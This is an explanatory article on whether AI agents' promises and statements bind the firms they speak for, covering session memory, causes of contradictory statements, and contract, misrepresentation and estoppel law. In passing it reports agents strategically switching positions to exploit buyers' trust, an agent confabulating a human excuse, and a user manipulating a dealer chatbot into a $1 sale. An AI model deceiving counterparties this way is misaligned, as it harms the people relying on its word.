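# Holding AI agents to what they said earlier, across sessions and counterparties

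## What it means to hold an AI agent to what it said

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for someone, such as answering customers, buying supplies or negotiating a contract. Firms and individuals have begun to let agents deal with outsiders on their behalf. An agent can tell an outsider one thing and later tell the same outsider, or a different one, something that conflicts with it. Holding the agent to what it said means that it has to stand by the earlier statement or openly correct it, or else someone has to compensate for the loss.

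For example, a supplier might use an agent to sell its production capacity. On Monday the agent tells buyer A that capacity is full until March, quotes a price, and promises to hold it for 30 days. On Tuesday, in a new conversation, it tells buyer B that capacity is available in January. On Friday it quotes buyer A a higher price.

The supplier is the agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation the agent speaks for, and the two buyers are its counterparties. On both Tuesday and Friday the agent makes a position switch, a later statement or act that contradicts an earlier one on the same matter. A can notice Friday's switch by comparing that day's quote with Monday's. The contradiction about January stays hidden unless the two buyers compare what the agent told them, and buyers competing for the same capacity have little reason to do that.

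### Which statements people expect to last

Monday's conversation contained a statement of fact and a promise. A longer negotiation would also contain other kinds of statements, and people do not expect all of them to hold for the same length of time.

| Kind of statement | Example from the supplier's agent | What the other side ordinarily expects |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | "Capacity is full until March." | Truth at the time, and a correction if things change while the other side is planning around it |
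| Promise | "We will hold this price for 30 days." | Performance for the whole term, even if costs rise |
| Offer | "500 units at this price if you order today." | An open door until the deadline, or until the supplier withdraws it |
| Position argued for a client | "The contract lets us charge for storage." | The best case for the supplier, whatever the speaker believes, and the same case throughout the dispute |
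| Bluff about a limit | "We cannot go any lower." | Very little; most buyers push back to see |

The promise has the clearest structure. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from earlier research on software agents. It represents a commitment as a tuple $\langle x, y, \varphi, \alpha, \rho, \delta \rangle$, meaning that a debtor $x$ owes a creditor $y$ the action $\alpha$ once the condition $\varphi$ holds, within the time window $\delta$, unless a release $\rho$ cancels the commitment. In the price hold, the creditor is buyer A, the action is a sale at Monday's price, the condition is that A places an order, and the window is 30 days. It is less clear whether the debtor is the agent or the supplier.

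The claim about capacity gets its force from reliance, since it has no creditor and no promised action. Reliance means acting on someone's statement in a way that leaves you worse off if the statement turns out false or the speaker withdraws it. If A books a more expensive factory for January because of Monday's answer, and January was free all along, A has lost money.

Bluffs are at the other end, because an agent can drop one without breaking its word. In a typical case from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents traded people's belongings, one agent asked $75 for an old folding bicycle, another countered with $55, and they settled on $65. Each agent gave up a price it had just argued for.

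It still seems right to treat "full until March" as a statement of fact, though it might also be a bluff to make the agent's capacity look scarce. A buyer knows that a seller will guard its lowest price and discounts what it hears about that, but the buyer cannot see the state of the seller's factory and has to plan around it. A statement that invites this kind of reliance is generally called a representation, a term that covers statements of intention and position as well as fact.

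### Why a new session starts blank

A human salesperson who contradicts on Friday what they promised on Monday would remember the promise, but an AI agent may not, because of how language models work.

A language model is a very large set of numbers, learned from text, that turns any passage into probabilities for what comes next. Software uses those probabilities to pick the next word (strictly, a piece of a word), adds it to the passage and repeats the step. Holding a conversation does not change the numbers, so the model can follow a discussion only because the software feeds it the whole exchange again at every turn. The most text it can take in at once is its context window. A session is one continuous conversation or run. Each new session starts with a new passage, so the model has no access to an earlier conversation unless someone copies it into that passage. Anthropic, which develops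 the Claude models, wrote in an engineering post quoted by VentureBeat that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before."

The usual remedy is a memory store, which keeps text outside the context window so that later sessions can read it. In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the store is a directory of files. The model issues commands to read, write, edit or delete them, and the developer's application carries the commands out. A standing instruction tells the model to check the directory before doing anything else, and warns that the context window may reset at any moment, losing whatever the model has not written down. So at most a note can reach Friday's session, and only if Monday's session wrote one. The note may also be deleted later, since Anthropic suggests that developers consider clearing out files that haven't been accessed for a long time. If a buyer accepts a 30-day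 price hold and then goes quiet for four weeks, the note recording it could be gone when the buyer returns.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, treats them as a different kind of system from agents that reset. An assistant that forgets each task when it ends doesn't carry its errors into the next one, but it also loses any promises it made. The survey therefore includes standing commitments in what a persistent agent has to retain, along with its permissions and task lists.

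Tang and colleagues call a promise empty when nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry it out, as when a chatbot that runs only when the user writes offers to send a reminder tomorrow. Anyone who knows the agent's configuration can tell that the promise is empty as soon as the agent makes it. A 30-day price hold seems empty in the same way if the agent offering it has no memory store and no access to the supplier's price list. The supplier could still honour the price if one of its staff happened to learn of it, but the agent could not do so by itself.

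### Four causes of a position switch

Suppose A finds out what the agent told B about January. Perhaps another customer cancelled on Monday evening and a slot opened. Both statements were then true when the agent made them, and nobody is to blame for the change. But A might fairly complain if the supplier knew that A was still planning around March and kept quiet. New information does much less to excuse Friday's price, because a 30-day hold is meant to make the supplier bear the risk of rising costs, such as a jump in the price of steel on Thursday.

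The agent may also have made an error, perhaps by misreading the production calendar on one of the two days. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a negotiation from a study of consumer markets in which the buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and the buyer's own agent agreed to $900. The agent's side gained nothing from this, which suggests an error. In Project Deal, an agent excused a slow reply by saying that it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic classed the detail as confabulated and suspected that the model was playing a human online. Errors like these call for the milder blame that goes with carelessness, and most of it belongs to whoever let the agent speak or spend without a check.

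An agent may also fail to keep its word because it forgets or because its answers vary at random. Friday's session may have had no note of Monday's promise. Even two sessions with identical information can answer the same question differently, because the software draws each word partly at random. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents drop a promise that nobody has cancelled. Their agents worked in a simulated company chat, where they promised a colleague to do something once a condition held and then had to do it after some unrelated messages. With no special instructions about promises, Llama-3.1-8B failed to act in 64% of these runs, gpt-6-luna in 36% and Qwen3.5-9B in 8%. Not all of these failures were forgetting, since one of the tasks left out text that the agent needed and some models asked for it instead of acting. But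 they all happened within a single continuous conversation, so they can't be explained by memory lost between sessions. A firm that lets a forgetful program make month-long promises is easier to blame than the program itself.

The last cause is strategy, where the agent switches in order to gain from it. The agent may have told A that capacity was full so that A would pay extra for a place in the queue, or raised the price on Friday because A had by then turned other suppliers away. A strategic switch deserves full blame because it exploits the other side's trust for profit. Agents have done this in experiments, at rates that vary widely with the model and the setting.

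If a supplier knows that its agent loses track of old quotes, sees that the lapses tend to favour the supplier, and does nothing, it has a strategy even if the agent has none. A forgotten promise and a cynically broken one can leave A with the same transcript and the same loss. This is a reason to separate what A is owed from what the supplier should do about its agent. A's claim to Monday's price does not depend on why the agent quoted a different one on Friday. But the supplier needs to know why to choose a remedy, because a better memory will cure forgetting but will not stop an agent from breaking promises for gain.

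### The model, the agent and the principal

"The AI" in "hold the AI to what it said" could mean three different things. One is the model, which cannot be the party to a promise because it speaks for many parties at once. In the Project Deal market whose trades were real, Claude Opus 4.5 represented every buyer and every seller. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which all ran on GPT-4o-mini and faced each other in about 120,000 negotiations. Agents with warmer instructions reached agreement more often, while more dominant ones took a larger share of the deals they closed. If the model had to stand by everything it said in those negotiations, the landlord's agent and the tenant's agent would have had to argue the same side.

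The deployed agent is a better candidate. It consists of the model together with one principal's instructions, tools and memory store. A developer can give it a rule about keeping promises and a list of the promises it has made. But it isn't always clear what counts as the same agent. The supplier might run forty sessions at once, switch to a newer model next month, or copy the memory store into a second agent. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) leaves open whether an agent is still the same one after its memory moves to a new substrate, and which of two copies is the original. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents also have trouble treating each other as distinct, long-lived peers, though they work well together when they can use one another like tools. This is perhaps because many of them start each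 session blank.

Buyer A does not need to settle any of this, because the supplier, who is the agent's principal, is still there on Friday. The supplier's name, factory and bank account outlast the session, and the supplier, not the agent, can deliver at Monday's price or pay for failing to. Tang and colleagues make a related distinction by excluding text that an agent writes on a user's behalf, such as a drafted email, from the agent's own commitments. When an agent bargains directly, its words bind its principal only through a legal step called attribution, which does not always succeed.

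It would help if the other side could see what the principal had authorised. *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relaying a Financial Times report, describes an idea Anthropic has explored, a signed document in which the user confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic declined to comment on the report.

The choice of model still matters. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for employees in six offices, and the researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and other instructions. The model affected how well an agent negotiated more than the instructions did. The result concerns bargaining, not honesty, but if it carried over, a supplier that wanted its agent to keep promises would gain more by picking a model that tends to keep them than by instructing the agent to do so.

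### Project Deal and how people honoured its trades

Agents already close deals of the kind in the example. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in 2022 Walmart began using an automated platform to renegotiate supplier contracts that its human negotiators could not have handled one by one. As of July 2026, companies were still working out how much authority to give such software, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Shao (2026) reports in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* that in November Amazon's online store for business software began letting companies give an agent a budget and a set of rules and leave the buying to it.

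Project Deal is small by comparison, but its organisers published far more about what happened. In December 2025 Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco, for under ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy. Their answers became the instructions for 69 agents, each with a budget of $100. The agents posted listings and haggled in the company's chat system for a week, and no one could step in or approve a trade. They closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, across more than 500 listed items. Anthropic said this was not how it thought people should deploy agents in the real world, and that policy and legal frameworks for such dealings "simply don't exist yet".

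The agents could not hand over goods, so the participants met afterwards and swapped their things in person, as Anthropic had promised they could. The company settled the money with gift cards, adding what each person had earned to their $100 and subtracting what they had spent. One man took home a snowboard identical to one he already owned, and a colleague spent a free day with someone's dog, as two agents had arranged. These bargains were easy to keep because the parties were co-workers, the median item cost $12, and the employer held the cash. A supplier and a buyer who have never met have none of these advantages.

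Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time and told the participants only at the end which one was real. Agents in the other three closed nearly 600 more deals, in similar language and with the same apparent finality, but nobody delivered anything. No one could have told from the transcripts which deals were binding, because the organisers had decided that outside the conversations.

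## When an agent's promises bind the firm it speaks for

Buyer A wants the price that the supplier's agent quoted on Monday. A's claim against the supplier starts with attribution, which means treating an automated system's output as the act of a person or firm. Attribution is not enough on its own, because a supplier that had quoted the price in person might still be free to withdraw it. The result also depends on the country. Most of the relevant decisions come from common-law countries such as the United States, England and Canada, where judges develop contract law case by case.

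### Whose words they are

In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), an insurer's computer had reinstated a driver's lapsed policy so that it covered an accident he had already had. The insurer blamed the computer, but a US appeals court enforced the policy. Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, quotes the decision: "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." The court assumed that a computer does only what its programmers direct. That was a fair description of an insurer's computer in 1972, but a language model composes answers that nobody wrote, so a firm could argue that the answers are not its own.

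Air Canada made an argument of this kind in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. As PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts, Jake Moffatt consulted the airline's chatbot after his grandmother died, and it told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused the refund. In February 2024 Christopher Rivers, a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and ruled that Air Canada is responsible for everything on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

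The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, and Sookman mentions a later report that it did not use AI.

A German court filled part of this gap in May 2026. Aesthetify, a company that offers beauty treatments, had an AI chatbot on its website. When asked whether the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot said yes, but neither man was. A consumer association sued. The company replied that the chatbot worked autonomously, that no human decided its individual answers, and that its training material did not contain the false claim.

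The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected all of this in a judgment that Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation, has put online. The court treated the chatbot as a technical means by which the company talked to customers, not as a third party. It found that the company had enough control over the chatbot, since it had stopped the false answers after the complaint with a new instruction and a keyword filter. This evidence is a little weak, because a firm can block one phrase afterwards without having foreseen the problem. But the court added that patients considering cosmetic treatment will obviously ask about a doctor's qualifications, so the company should have checked that answer before launch.

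The Hamm judgment concerns unfair competition, and it produced an injunction, not a contract. The court allowed an appeal, and the judgment was not yet final in June, according to Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026). A Munich court similarly issued a temporary order barring Google from spreading false claims about two publishers in its AI search summaries. The Munich court treated the summaries as Google's own words, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*.

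DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar US decision as of June. But a California statute enacted in 2025, AB 316, rules out part of Air Canada's argument there. It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

In a July 2026 statement described in Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, found no English authority on whether an AI can make a statement "on behalf" of a person or firm. The taskforce thought that a firm may be liable if it presents a chatbot as speaking for it. The UK's competition regulator, the CMA, says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for an AI agent as it is for an employee, even if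 another company supplied the agent. The CMA warns of fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaches of consumer law.

A Chinese court seems to have taken the opposite view in late 2025. A user named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and disputed its answer. According to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay*, the chatbot replied, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan," and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) explains that the court held that an AI cannot declare a legal intention of its own, that this chatbot was not the provider's agent or messenger, and that Liang could not reasonably rely on the promise.

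The difference probably lies in what each firm had set its chatbot to do. Liang's chatbot answered questions on any subject and nobody had set it up to offer compensation, whereas Air Canada's answered questions about the airline's own fares. The Hangzhou court noted no evidence that the provider had used the software to convey a particular intention to pay. A supplier that puts an agent online to quote its prices is using it to convey that kind of intention, so Monday's quote very likely counts as the supplier's own.

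### A tool, or an agent in the legal sense

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has turned this approach into a template that countries can enact. Its Model Law on Automated Contracting was adopted in 2024 and published with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on whose act an automated system's output is. If they have no agreement, it is the act of the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome is unexpected. The guide describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality", and suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefits from the action. In the example, each of these is the supplier.

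Deborah DeMott, who drafted the standard modern summary of US agency law, takes a similar view in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). According to Mik's *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), DeMott regards agentic software as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". In law, an agent is a person who consents to act for another person, owes them loyalty and can pay for the losses the agent causes. Software doesn't meet this definition because it cannot consent and owns nothing it could pay with.

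The distinction matters most when an agent exceeds its instructions. If a human salesperson held a price without permission, A would have to rely on apparent authority, a rule that binds a principal whose own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe the agent had permission. DeMott thinks this rule could also help people who deal with AI agents, since they cannot see the agent's instructions. Mik doubts it, because a shopper on Amazon's website does not think of Amazon and its bot as two parties, and if the bot is only a tool, nobody needs the rule to hold Amazon liable.

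Both views give the same result for Monday's price, because quoting prices was the agent's job. But suppose the agent had offered A a tenth of the supplier's shares. On the apparent-authority view, A loses, because no sensible buyer would think a sales agent could give away shares in the company. On the tool view, the offer counts as the supplier's own, so the supplier is bound unless it shows that the offer was an obvious mistake, which it probably could.

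Other scholars make more use of agency law. Kolt (2026) draws on it to identify problems with AI agents, such as how much discretion they have and whether they are loyal, and doubts that the usual remedies of incentives and monitoring will work on systems that act very fast and can't be interpreted. Desai and Riedl (2026) are more hopeful, arguing that ordinary software architecture addresses several of agency law's concerns, arguably better than the law disciplines a human agent. Much of this work is about how a principal controls its own agent, so it conflicts with DeMott less than it first appears to. A buyer can treat the software as the supplier's tool while the supplier uses ideas from agency law to control it.

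DeMott also warns that agency law has side effects. One of its rules treats a principal as knowing any fact its agent knows that matters to the agent's duties. Mik points out that a firm could then be deemed to know everything its AI knows. The supplier's agent would be an extreme case, because it may have read something different in each of its forty sessions.

### When the model changes or serves both sides

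If the supplier replaces the model on Wednesday, the change does not affect Monday's promise under Article 7, because the promise was the supplier's from the start. The promise would also have survived if a human salesperson had made it and then resigned.

A contract can make the choice of model matter, though. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) drafted contract terms for the European Law Institute in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*. The draft dates from May 2026, when the Institute had not yet approved it. One term lets the parties list the systems they may use or set specifications that a system must meet. If the supplier switches to a model that does not qualify, the draft offers three consequences. The new model's actions may fall outside these terms, which leaves A with whatever national law provides. The switch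 may count as a breach of contract. Or the supplier may have to stand by what the new model does and compensate A for any loss. The last option protects A best, and it can also take away the supplier's right to disown unexpected results.

One model can also act for both sides, as Claude did for every buyer and seller in Project Deal. A human agent doing this would need both principals' informed consent. Attributing the agent's knowledge to each principal would create a worse problem, since the buyer and seller would each be deemed to know the other's secret limit. The tool view avoids this because two people can use the same tool for different jobs. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner would hold each party on a shared platform responsible only for the kinds of action it would otherwise take itself, so the seller would answer for the quotes and the buyer for the orders.

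Parties other than the firm may also influence the model, and this is a harder problem. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for "shadow principals", whose presence behind AI agents undermines the law's goals. Lee would adapt agency law rather than abandon it. The UN model law does not address the matter, and it does not affect any claim the supplier may have against the company that provides the system.

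### Whether the price hold binds

Monday's quote was an offer. If A had ordered on Thursday, the two firms would have had a contract at Monday's price, even if no human at the supplier had read the exchange. Under the UN model law, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it, and nearly every US state has a similar statute. So if an agent running many sessions sells the same January slot to several buyers, each buyer has a contract, and the supplier owes damages to all but one.

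But A has not ordered, and when the agent quotes a higher price on Friday, A learns that the old offer is gone. Under the traditional common law, the promise to hold the price for 30 days does not prevent this. In June 1874 John Dodds offered George Dickinson a property for £800 and promised in writing to leave the offer open until nine o'clock on Friday morning. On Thursday Dickinson heard that Dodds was selling to someone else, and he hurried to accept before the deadline. The English Court of Appeal ruled in *Dickinson v. Dodds* (1876) that he was too late. He had given nothing in return for the promise to wait, so it did not bind Dodds, and he knew before accepting that Dodds had changed his mind.

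A could have avoided this by paying even a small sum for the hold, which would have turned it into an option contract. Several legal systems also protect buyers who pay nothing. Under section 2-205 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly all of the United States, a merchant's signed assurance that an offer will stay open binds the merchant for the stated time, up to three months. German law goes further and makes any offer binding for the period it sets, unless the offeror has ruled this out. Under the UN convention on international sales of goods, an offer can't be revoked if it indicates that it is irrevocable, which a 30-day price hold most likely does.

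The US rule would probably cover the supplier's hold, but it might not for two reasons. First, the assurance must be signed. An electronic signature counts if the sender meant to sign, and it is arguable whether a company name at the foot of an agent's message shows that intent. Second, the rule covers only goods. An order for 500 units qualifies even if the supplier makes them specially, but a month of factory time might be a service.

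If these rules do not help, A can turn to promissory estoppel, which enforces some promises because the other side acted on them. Under Section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US law, a promise is binding if the promisor should reasonably have expected it to lead someone to act or refrain from acting, it did so, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. The court may limit the remedy "as justice requires".

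*Drennan v. Star Paving* (1958) applied this reasoning to a quoted price. A paving company phoned Drennan, a general contractor, and quoted $7,131.60 for work at a school. Drennan used the figure in his own bid and won the job. The next day the company told him it had made a mistake and would not do the work for less than $15,000. He found another firm that charged $10,948.60, and the Supreme Court of California awarded him the difference of $3,817. The company had never promised to keep its offer open, but the court implied such a promise because the company knew Drennan would have to rely on its price before he could accept it.

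A has a stronger case than Drennan in one respect, because the agent did promise to hold the price. But A must also show that it relied on that promise. If A put Monday's price into a bid of its own, or turned away a rival supplier because of it, section 90 should hold the supplier to the quote or make it pay for the loss, but not if A merely filed the quote away. The court in *Drennan* also warned that a buyer risks losing this protection if it tries to reopen the bargaining after winning its own bid. A would be worse off in England, where courts generally let people use promissory estoppel to defend against a claim but not to bring one.

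### Statements of fact

"Full until March" was not a promise, so A would need a different claim, such as negligent misrepresentation. According to Sookman's account of *Moffatt*, a claimant must show that the other side owed it a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on the statement and suffered loss. A's loss would be the extra cost of the factory it booked for January. If A had booked nothing, it would have no claim, even if the statement was false.

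Carelessness is hard to identify when software wrote the statement. Young (2026), in *When chatbots mislead*, points out that the traditional law of misrepresentation depends on human intention and agency. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the UK taskforce's answer is to look for carelessness in how people designed, tested and deployed the system. For the supplier, this might mean asking whether anyone had checked that the agent read the production calendar correctly. Fraud would be harder to prove, since A would normally have to show that somebody at the supplier knew the answer was false or did not care whether it was true.

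The supplier might reply that the agent was only bluffing. Courts generally give no remedy for a bluff about a seller's lowest price, but inventing outside facts is riskier. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm* (1952), Massachusetts's highest court let a tenant sue a landlord who got a higher rent by inventing a rival offer. A false claim about a full factory seems similar. A position argued for a client, such as a reading of the storage clause, doesn't bind anyone as a promise, though a court may later stop a party that won on one position from arguing the opposite.

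The statement may have been true on Monday and become false that evening, when a cancellation opened the January slot. In *With v. O'Flanagan* (1936), a doctor selling his practice truthfully told the buyers in January that it brought in £2,000 a year. He then fell ill and patients left. By the time the buyers signed in May, the practice was taking about £5 a week, and nobody had told them. The English Court of Appeal let them cancel the purchase. It treated the doctor's statement as continuing until the contract, so he had to correct it once it became false.

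A can make the same argument if it pays the supplier extra for a place in the March queue after the slot has opened. The supplier would have a weak defence if it said that it did not know of any statement that needed correcting because Monday's session was over. Its own calendar showed the open slot on Tuesday, when its agent offered January to B, and the supplier chose an agent that did not keep track of what it had told A. A's argument is weaker if it took its business to another factory, because the duty in *With v. O'Flanagan* protects someone who goes on to contract with the person who made the statement.

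### The supplier's ways out

The agent might have left a digit off Monday's price. In most common-law countries, a seller can escape a contract if the buyer knew the price was a mistake, but it is not obvious what a buyer knows when its software accepted the offer. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this question in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and a fault in its systems cut it off from outside market prices. B2C2's trading program then used an emergency price its programmer had set and sold ether to other customers at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day.

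The court ruled against Quoine. The programs were deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, so the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known. The programmer had not expected anyone to trade under such a mistake, so the trades stood. One judge dissented because any honest trader who saw those prices would have realised at once that something was wrong. The majority's test does not carry over well to language models, whose outputs nobody sets in advance. If A's purchasing agent accepted a price at a hundredth of the usual level, asking what the model's developer had in mind during training would not help much.

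Article 8 of the UN model law, which is optional for countries that adopt the rest, is closer to the dissent. It stops A from relying on the agent's action if the supplier could not reasonably have expected it and A knew, or ought to have known, that the supplier did not expect it. The supplier would be bound by a price 3% too low, because A had no reason to notice, but probably not by a price at a hundredth of the usual level. As AI errors become better known, suppliers may find it harder to show that they could not have expected one. The Hamm court thought that Aesthetify should have foreseen that its chatbot might hallucinate, and a court could say the same of a supplier that lets a language model quote prices unchecked.

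A customer who tricks the software is in a worse position than A. In 2023 a visitor to a California car dealer's website told its chatbot to agree with everything, then got it to accept one dollar for a Chevrolet Tahoe. He could hardly claim he believed the dealer meant it. The Hamm court left open whether a firm is responsible for false statements that a user provokes with leading questions.

Disputes will be harder to resolve when an offer is good but believable. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) describes a BMW owner, Zack Giacomelli, who received an offer from a dealer's chatbot that would have paid off his car loan, but the dealer soon called to revoke it. Hughes considered the offer quite reasonable, and if it was, the dealer could not easily argue that Giacomelli should have spotted an error. But ordinary contract law let the dealer withdraw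 the offer without showing a mistake, unless Giacomelli had already accepted it or the dealer had validly committed to keep it open.

Firms that expect such trouble can agree in advance on how to handle it. The European draft offers several versions of a term on unexpected outcomes. In the simplest, the supplier is not bound by any outcome that meets the contract's definition of unexpected. Another lets the supplier object promptly, after which both sides review what happened. A third frees the supplier if it gives prompt notice, but also lets it choose to accept the unexpected deal. That choice seems generous to the supplier, which could accept the deals that favor it and reject the rest. Under the fourth, a supplier that does not give prompt notice can no longer use the unexpected outcome as an excuse.

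Disclaimers are the cheaper precaution. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law part 2* advises firms to tell users clearly that a chatbot is AI-powered and that its output may be wrong. Conspicuous notices like these helped the provider in Hangzhou, but they may do less for a firm whose chatbot discusses the firm's own business. When Aesthetify argued that everyone knows AI makes mistakes, the Hamm court replied that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if it thought customers distrusted chatbots.

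A specific disclaimer should work better than a general one, at least between businesses. If the supplier's agent states in every quote that no price is final until a named employee confirms it, then A has no offer to accept and little reason to rely on the figure. Waiting for confirmation slows the process, though, and speed was probably why the supplier wanted an agent. A general warning of possible errors conflicts with an accompanying promise to hold a price for 30 days.

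If the deal reaches a written contract, the supplier's standard form will often contain a merger clause, which states that the document is the whole agreement. If the agent promised A free storage on Monday but the contract A signs does not mention it, the clause will usually defeat A's claim to free storage. It will not necessarily defeat a claim that the agent misled A about capacity, since A may have signed because of a false statement even if the document is the whole agreement. English courts require clear words to exclude liability for misrepresentation, and by statute the exclusion must also be reasonable. US courts vary, but a general merger clause often fails to block a claim of fraud.

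People who rely on a government's chatbot have much less protection than A. In 2024 The Markup, a news site, found that New York City's chatbot for businesses was telling employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal. An employer who followed this advice could not count on it as a defence. US courts very rarely hold the government to its staff's mistakes, and they have little reason to be stricter about its software. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a former Navy welder had asked Navy staff how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. They gave him an outdated rule, and he lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court refused to restore the money, because only Congress can authorise payments from the Treasury. English law is more generous in principle, since a public body may have to keep a clear promise, but not one it had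 no power to make. So if A had asked a customs chatbot for the duty on its January shipment and set its prices using a wrong answer, it would most likely still owe the full amount.

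## Judicial estoppel and other bars on contradictory positions

Suppose the supplier's agent tells an arbitrator that the contract allows storage charges. Promissory estoppel does not apply, because the statement is not a promise and buyer A disputes it instead of relying on it. But if the supplier wins and then argues the opposite in its next case because that is now more profitable, it may win both cases on contradictory claims.

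Estoppel refers to legal rules that stop a party from going back on an earlier position or assurance. Judicial estoppel is the kind that fits this case. It stops a party from contradicting a position it won with in an earlier legal proceeding.

### The river boundary in *New Hampshire v. Maine*

In the 1970s New Hampshire and Maine had a dispute over lobster fishing. To draw their boundary at sea, they had to know where it left the mouth of the Piscataqua River. A royal decree of 1740 had put the border there at the "Middle of the River". The two states agreed that this meant the middle of the main shipping channel, and in 1977 the Supreme Court entered a judgment on those terms. In 2000 New Hampshire sued over the stretch of river further inland, now arguing that the border ran along the Maine shore. That would have given it the whole river and a naval shipyard.

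In the U.S. Supreme Court's *New Hampshire v. Maine* of 2001, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg weighed three factors:

- **Clear inconsistency.** The later position has to conflict plainly with the earlier one. No reading of "middle" puts the border on one bank.
- **Success.** The party must usually have persuaded the first court. If it did not, a second court can accept the new position without contradicting anyone. Here the Court had adopted the states' reading in 1977.
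- **Unfair advantage.** New Hampshire had benefited from the first reading, and it wanted the second in order to gain more at Maine's expense.

The Court dismissed the case. It added that these factors are neither strict requirements nor a complete list.

New Hampshire replied that it had only compromised in 1977. But the compromise had secured it a settlement, which it told the Court was in each state's best interest and which the Court approved as a proper resolution of the facts and the law. New Hampshire also said it had agreed without properly researching the history. The Court accepted that a party may sometimes escape judicial estoppel if its earlier position came from "inadvertence or mistake", but it found no mistake here because New Hampshire's own briefs from the 1970s discussed the history at length, and the documents it now relied on had been available then too.

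How much courts should forgive is still unsettled. Thomas Keathley was in bankruptcy when he sued a construction company for negligence in 2021, and did not tell the bankruptcy court about the claim. He corrected his filings as soon as the company raised the omission. The lower courts still threw out his suit, because he had known the facts and might have gained by hiding them. In June 2026 a unanimous Supreme Court set that ruling aside in *Keathley v. Buddy Ayers Construction, Incorporated*. Jackson (2026), writing for the Court, called the lower court's test "both too rigid and too broad". According to the law firm Benesch, the Court objected that the test treated nearly every omission as deliberate. Courts must now consider all the circumstances, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *SCOTUS News* (2026). That is fairer to people who make honest mistakes, but a practitioner quoted in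 Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Eases Path for Debtors Who Omit Bankruptcy Claims* complained that it leaves "no defined standard to apply".

### Positions taken outside a court

ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names, required anyone applying to run a new domain ending, such as .africa, to give up the right to sue ICANN. It rejected an application for .africa from a nonprofit called DotConnectAfrica, which took the dispute to a panel of three arbitrators. DotConnectAfrica repeatedly told the panel that it should have a fuller hearing because the waiver barred it from going to court. The panel agreed and gave it seven procedural advantages, including access to documents, live witnesses and an award of nearly $200,000 in costs. The panel also told ICANN to resume considering the application. ICANN did so, rejected it again, and chose a rival backed by the African Union Commission.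 DotConnectAfrica then sued ICANN in Los Angeles.

In *DotConnectAfrica Trust v. Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2021), the California Court of Appeal held DotConnectAfrica to what it had earlier told arbitrators. Judicial estoppel applied because the arbitration was enough like a court proceeding, with lawyers, evidence, sworn witnesses and a reasoned 63-page ruling. DotConnectAfrica argued that it had not acted in bad faith, but California does not require bad faith. The rule can apply when the same party took two totally inconsistent positions, succeeded with the first, and did not take the first out of ignorance, fraud or mistake. Even then, a judge may decline to apply it.

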